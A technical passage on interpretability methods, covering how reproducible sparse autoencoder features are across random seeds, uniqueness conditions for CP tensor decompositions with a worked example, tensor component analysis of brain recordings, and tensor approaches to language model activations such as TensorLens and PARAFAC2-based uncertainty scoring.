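Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both autoencoders saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. They paired the two autoencoders' features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this definition, the two runs shared 42% of their features.

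Across nine runs with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Some of these features had clear descriptions that accurately predicted when the features were active, so a single run misses features that a researcher could have interpreted.

Later studies used other measures, which makes the results look further apart than they are:

| Study | Model | Features | Measure of agreement | Result |
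|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | shared by two runs | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | shared by two runs | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | mean cosine of paired features | 0.80 |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | found in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |

Song and colleagues found that agreement depends strongly on how often a feature is active. The mean cosine was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common.

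Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders agreed less across seeds than those with an ordinary sparsity penalty, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* confirms this for GPT-2. Song and colleagues found the opposite after tuning each type for consistency. Their ordinary autoencoders had many rarely active features, which lowered their average consistency. On GPT-2, the ordinary type was more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK autoencoder with about as many active features.

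In the GPT-2 study, which used 96 seeds, about 10% of the features reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. Increasing the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens lowered this share, but it levelled off near 8%. Removing these unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions.

The study suggests that unstable features are different choices of directions within the same subspace. To test whether this could happen, the researchers generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in the same plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary violates Hillar and Sommer's condition.

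The explanation is less certain for GPT-2. The unstable features span a subspace with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. Two random subspaces of this size overlap considerably, and knowing that a feature lies in such a subspace reveals little about what it represents. A control experiment gives better evidence that stability reflects something the model learned. In autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

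Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, and compared each autoencoder with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a TopK variant on Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens were enough for similar reconstruction, but only 2% of the features met Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that training on a random fraction of the data eventually yields the same features as training on all of it, but the proof assumes that the data determine the features.

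### What a third mode assumes

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the weak theoretical foundations of current decomposition methods among the field's open problems. The CP decomposition has uniqueness theorems that do not rely on sparsity, but they apply only to activations that fit its form.

Suppose we record one token's activations for each prompt and repeat this under several conditions, such as different wordings, layers or training checkpoints. The result is a tensor with the modes prompt, coordinate and condition. In a CP decomposition, a condition can only strengthen or weaken a component as a whole. The component's direction and the ratios between its strengths on different prompts must be the same in every condition. For example, if a new wording doubles a component's strength on one prompt, it must double that component's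 strength on every prompt.

For layers, this is only partly plausible. Skip connections carry a direction forward unchanged, but later layers can rewrite it. Suppose that a component points along (1, 0) in one layer and along (0, 1) in the next, with the same strengths a on the prompts. The CP model then needs two terms:

a⊗(1, 0)⊗(1, 0) + a⊗(0, 1)⊗(0, 1).

Both terms contain a, so the data determine at best their sum, as a block term, and not each term separately. The same problem arises across training checkpoints, because directions can drift as the weights change. Constant directions are more plausible across different wordings of a prompt, because the weights stay the same.

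To see how the conditions affect uniqueness, suppose that a model represents the sentiment and the formality of a text in two coordinates:

```
             strength on two prompts    direction
sentiment           (1, 2)               (2, 1)
formality           (3, 1)               (1, 1)
```

We record the original prompts, an emphatic wording that doubles sentiment, and a polite wording that doubles formality. With prompts in the rows and coordinates in the columns, the activations are:

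```
original:      emphatic:      polite:
| 5  4 |       | 7  5 |       | 8  7 |
| 5  3 |       | 9  5 |       | 6  4 |
```

The original activations alone also equal (4, 3)(2, 1)ᵀ + (3, 1)(−1, 0)ᵀ. In this alternative decomposition, sentiment is stronger on the first prompt, although it is really stronger on the second. But the alternative can't fit the activations for the emphatic wording. Its second component doesn't affect the second coordinate, so the second column of those activations would have to be a multiple of (4, 3), and it is (5, 5). Kruskal's condition holds for this tensor, which also rules out all other alternatives with two components.

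If one new wording instead doubled both components and the other tripled both, the rival would fit all three tables, because its components could be scaled the same way. As with the test scores, adding more wordings can't determine the components if each wording scales both by the same factor.

### Choosing prompts to separate components

An experimenter can supply the missing variation by choosing suitable prompts and wordings. The two components have to vary separately across both the prompts and the wordings. If sentiment and formality always occur in the same ratio on the original prompts, their prompt vectors are parallel, and no choice of wordings makes the decomposition unique. A suitable set would include cheerful and gloomy prompts in both formal and casual language, each in several wordings.

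A wording may change both components, and the experimenter does not need to know by how much. But the ratio between the two changes must vary from one wording to another, preferably by a lot, because nearly proportional changes make the recovered components very sensitive to noise.

The experiment can also test whether the CP form is appropriate. In the example, subtracting the original activations from the emphatic ones leaves

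```
| 2  1 |
| 4  2 |  =  (1, 2)(2, 1)ᵀ,
```

which is the sentiment component alone. If a wording changes only one component, this difference must have rank one, whatever other components are present. This is the closest equivalent to a chemist's measurement of a pure compound. If the difference has a higher rank, either the wording changed several components or a component did not keep its profile. Normalisation could cause the latter, because it divides each token's vector by a measure of its size. Strengthening one component then weakens the others by a different factor on each prompt.

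Separating many components requires many wordings of each prompt. With 768 coordinates and at least as many prompts as components, Kruskal's condition allows at most 766 more components than wordings. A set of 16,384 components, as large as the GPT-2 dictionaries, would therefore need 15,618 wordings of every prompt. Chiantini and Ottaviani's bound requires only 340 wordings, but it guarantees uniqueness only for generic factors.

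### Tensor component analysis of brain recordings

Neuroscientists have more experience with CP models of this kind, which they call tensor component analysis. Alex Williams and colleagues popularised the method in 2018. They arranged recordings in a tensor indexed by neuron, time within a trial, and trial. Each component has a group of neurons, a time course, and a strength that can change from trial to trial. They applied the method to an artificial network, to mice navigating a maze, and to monkeys learning to use a brain–machine interface. They also compared fits from many random starts. As in chemistry, agreement between starts makes a poor fit less likely but does not show that the activity has the CP form.

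According to *WormTensor*, a paper on whole-brain recordings from worms, the method can extract gradual changes in the activity of mouse neurons during learning. It can do this because the trial mode gives each component its own strength on every trial.

Later studies have linked components to behaviour. *Dynamic organization of cerebellar climbing fiber response and synchrony* analyses 6,445 response profiles from neurons in the cerebellum, with a separate mode for combinations of cue and response. One component peaked 200 milliseconds after the cue, occurred mainly when the animal responded correctly, and grew stronger with learning. Another peaked at 100 milliseconds and occurred mainly with false alarms. These links are good evidence that the components capture something relevant to the task. However, the model's four components account for only about half of the variance, and the uniqueness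 theorems do not cover the rest.

The results also depend on how researchers build the tensor. *Single-Trial Representations of Decision-Related Variables by Decomposed Frontal Corticostriatal Ensemble Activity* averages firing over 200 milliseconds because this gave clearer components than 50 milliseconds did. *Dynamic overrepresentation of accumbal cues in food- and opioid-seeking rats* uses the first eight trials of each session because some rats completed only eight and the trial mode must have the same length for every rat. The study found four groups of neurons that resembled the clusters found by a standard method. This agreement supports the groups, although both methods used the same recordings.

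Some questions can be answered without unique components. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* compares how many degrees of freedom recordings have along each mode. Activity in the visual cortex was simplest along the neuron mode, while activity in the motor cortex was simplest along the condition mode. In idealised linear models, the visual pattern arises when neurons respond to external signals, and the motor pattern arises when the neurons' own dynamics drive their activity. The comparison uses the size of a subspace, so it doesn't matter which directions are used to describe it.

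Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, argue that fixed patterns across neurons can miss important structure, such as a sequence of activity that moves through a population. Each of their components combines a fixed profile in one mode with an arbitrary matrix over the other two, so a single component can describe a whole sequence. But a sum of components whose profiles are all in the same mode is an ordinary matrix factorisation of the flattened tensor. Those components can be mixed with one another without changing their sum, so the analyst needs an extra rule to make them unique.

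### Tensors of language model activations

Language model researchers have done little comparable work. In their August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues call interpretability the second least developed use of tensor methods, after tokenization, but also the most promising. Apart from a paper on notation, they discuss three works, none of which fits a CP or PARAFAC2 model to hidden states. One is Pearce and colleagues' study of bilinear layers. Another is PolySAE, which adds products of features to a sparse autoencoder's decoder to distinguish a compound concept from the co-occurrence of its parts.

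The third, *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026), writes an entire transformer as one fourth-order tensor that maps every coordinate of every input token to every coordinate of every output token. It runs the model on an input, treats the attention weights and normalisation factors from that run as constants, and replaces each activation function φ(z) with multiplication by the number φ(z)/z. Every step is then linear, apart from constant biases, and combining the steps gives the tensor. For 128 tokens with 768 coordinates each, the tensor has about 9.7 billion entries.

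TensorLens doesn't provide unique parts, because Atad and colleagues don't split the tensor into components, and even the tensor depends on which quantities they hold constant. For example, if a model outputs x₁x₂ and the input is (2, 3), the output is 6, which equals 3x₁, 2x₂ or 1.5x₁ + x₂. All three linear formulas are exact for this input, but they differ on which coordinate matters. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some of their rules for simplicity. The tensor also changes with the input, so a component found for one sentence need not appear for another.

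The tensor can still be useful. Atad and colleagues reduced it to a table of how much each input token affects each output token, then masked the most important tokens first. In BERT, this changed the final activations more than masking tokens in the order given by earlier methods. The results were less clear for models that generate text. They also averaged the tensors for three examples of a relation, such as that between an occupation and its workplace. On most relations, the average predicted Pythia-1B's answers for new examples better than an earlier linear method did. Some of the structure therefore carries over between inputs, but this does not identify separate mechanisms.

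*Every Response Counts* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies PARAFAC2 to systems of several language models that work together, using embeddings of the text the models write, not their hidden states. PARAFAC2 suits these data because it allows repeated runs to have different numbers of steps. If a few components can't reproduce the runs accurately, the method treats the system's answer as uncertain. On mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a correct one about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for the best alternative. The score depends only on the size of the reconstruction error, so it would be the same for any set of components that fits equally well.
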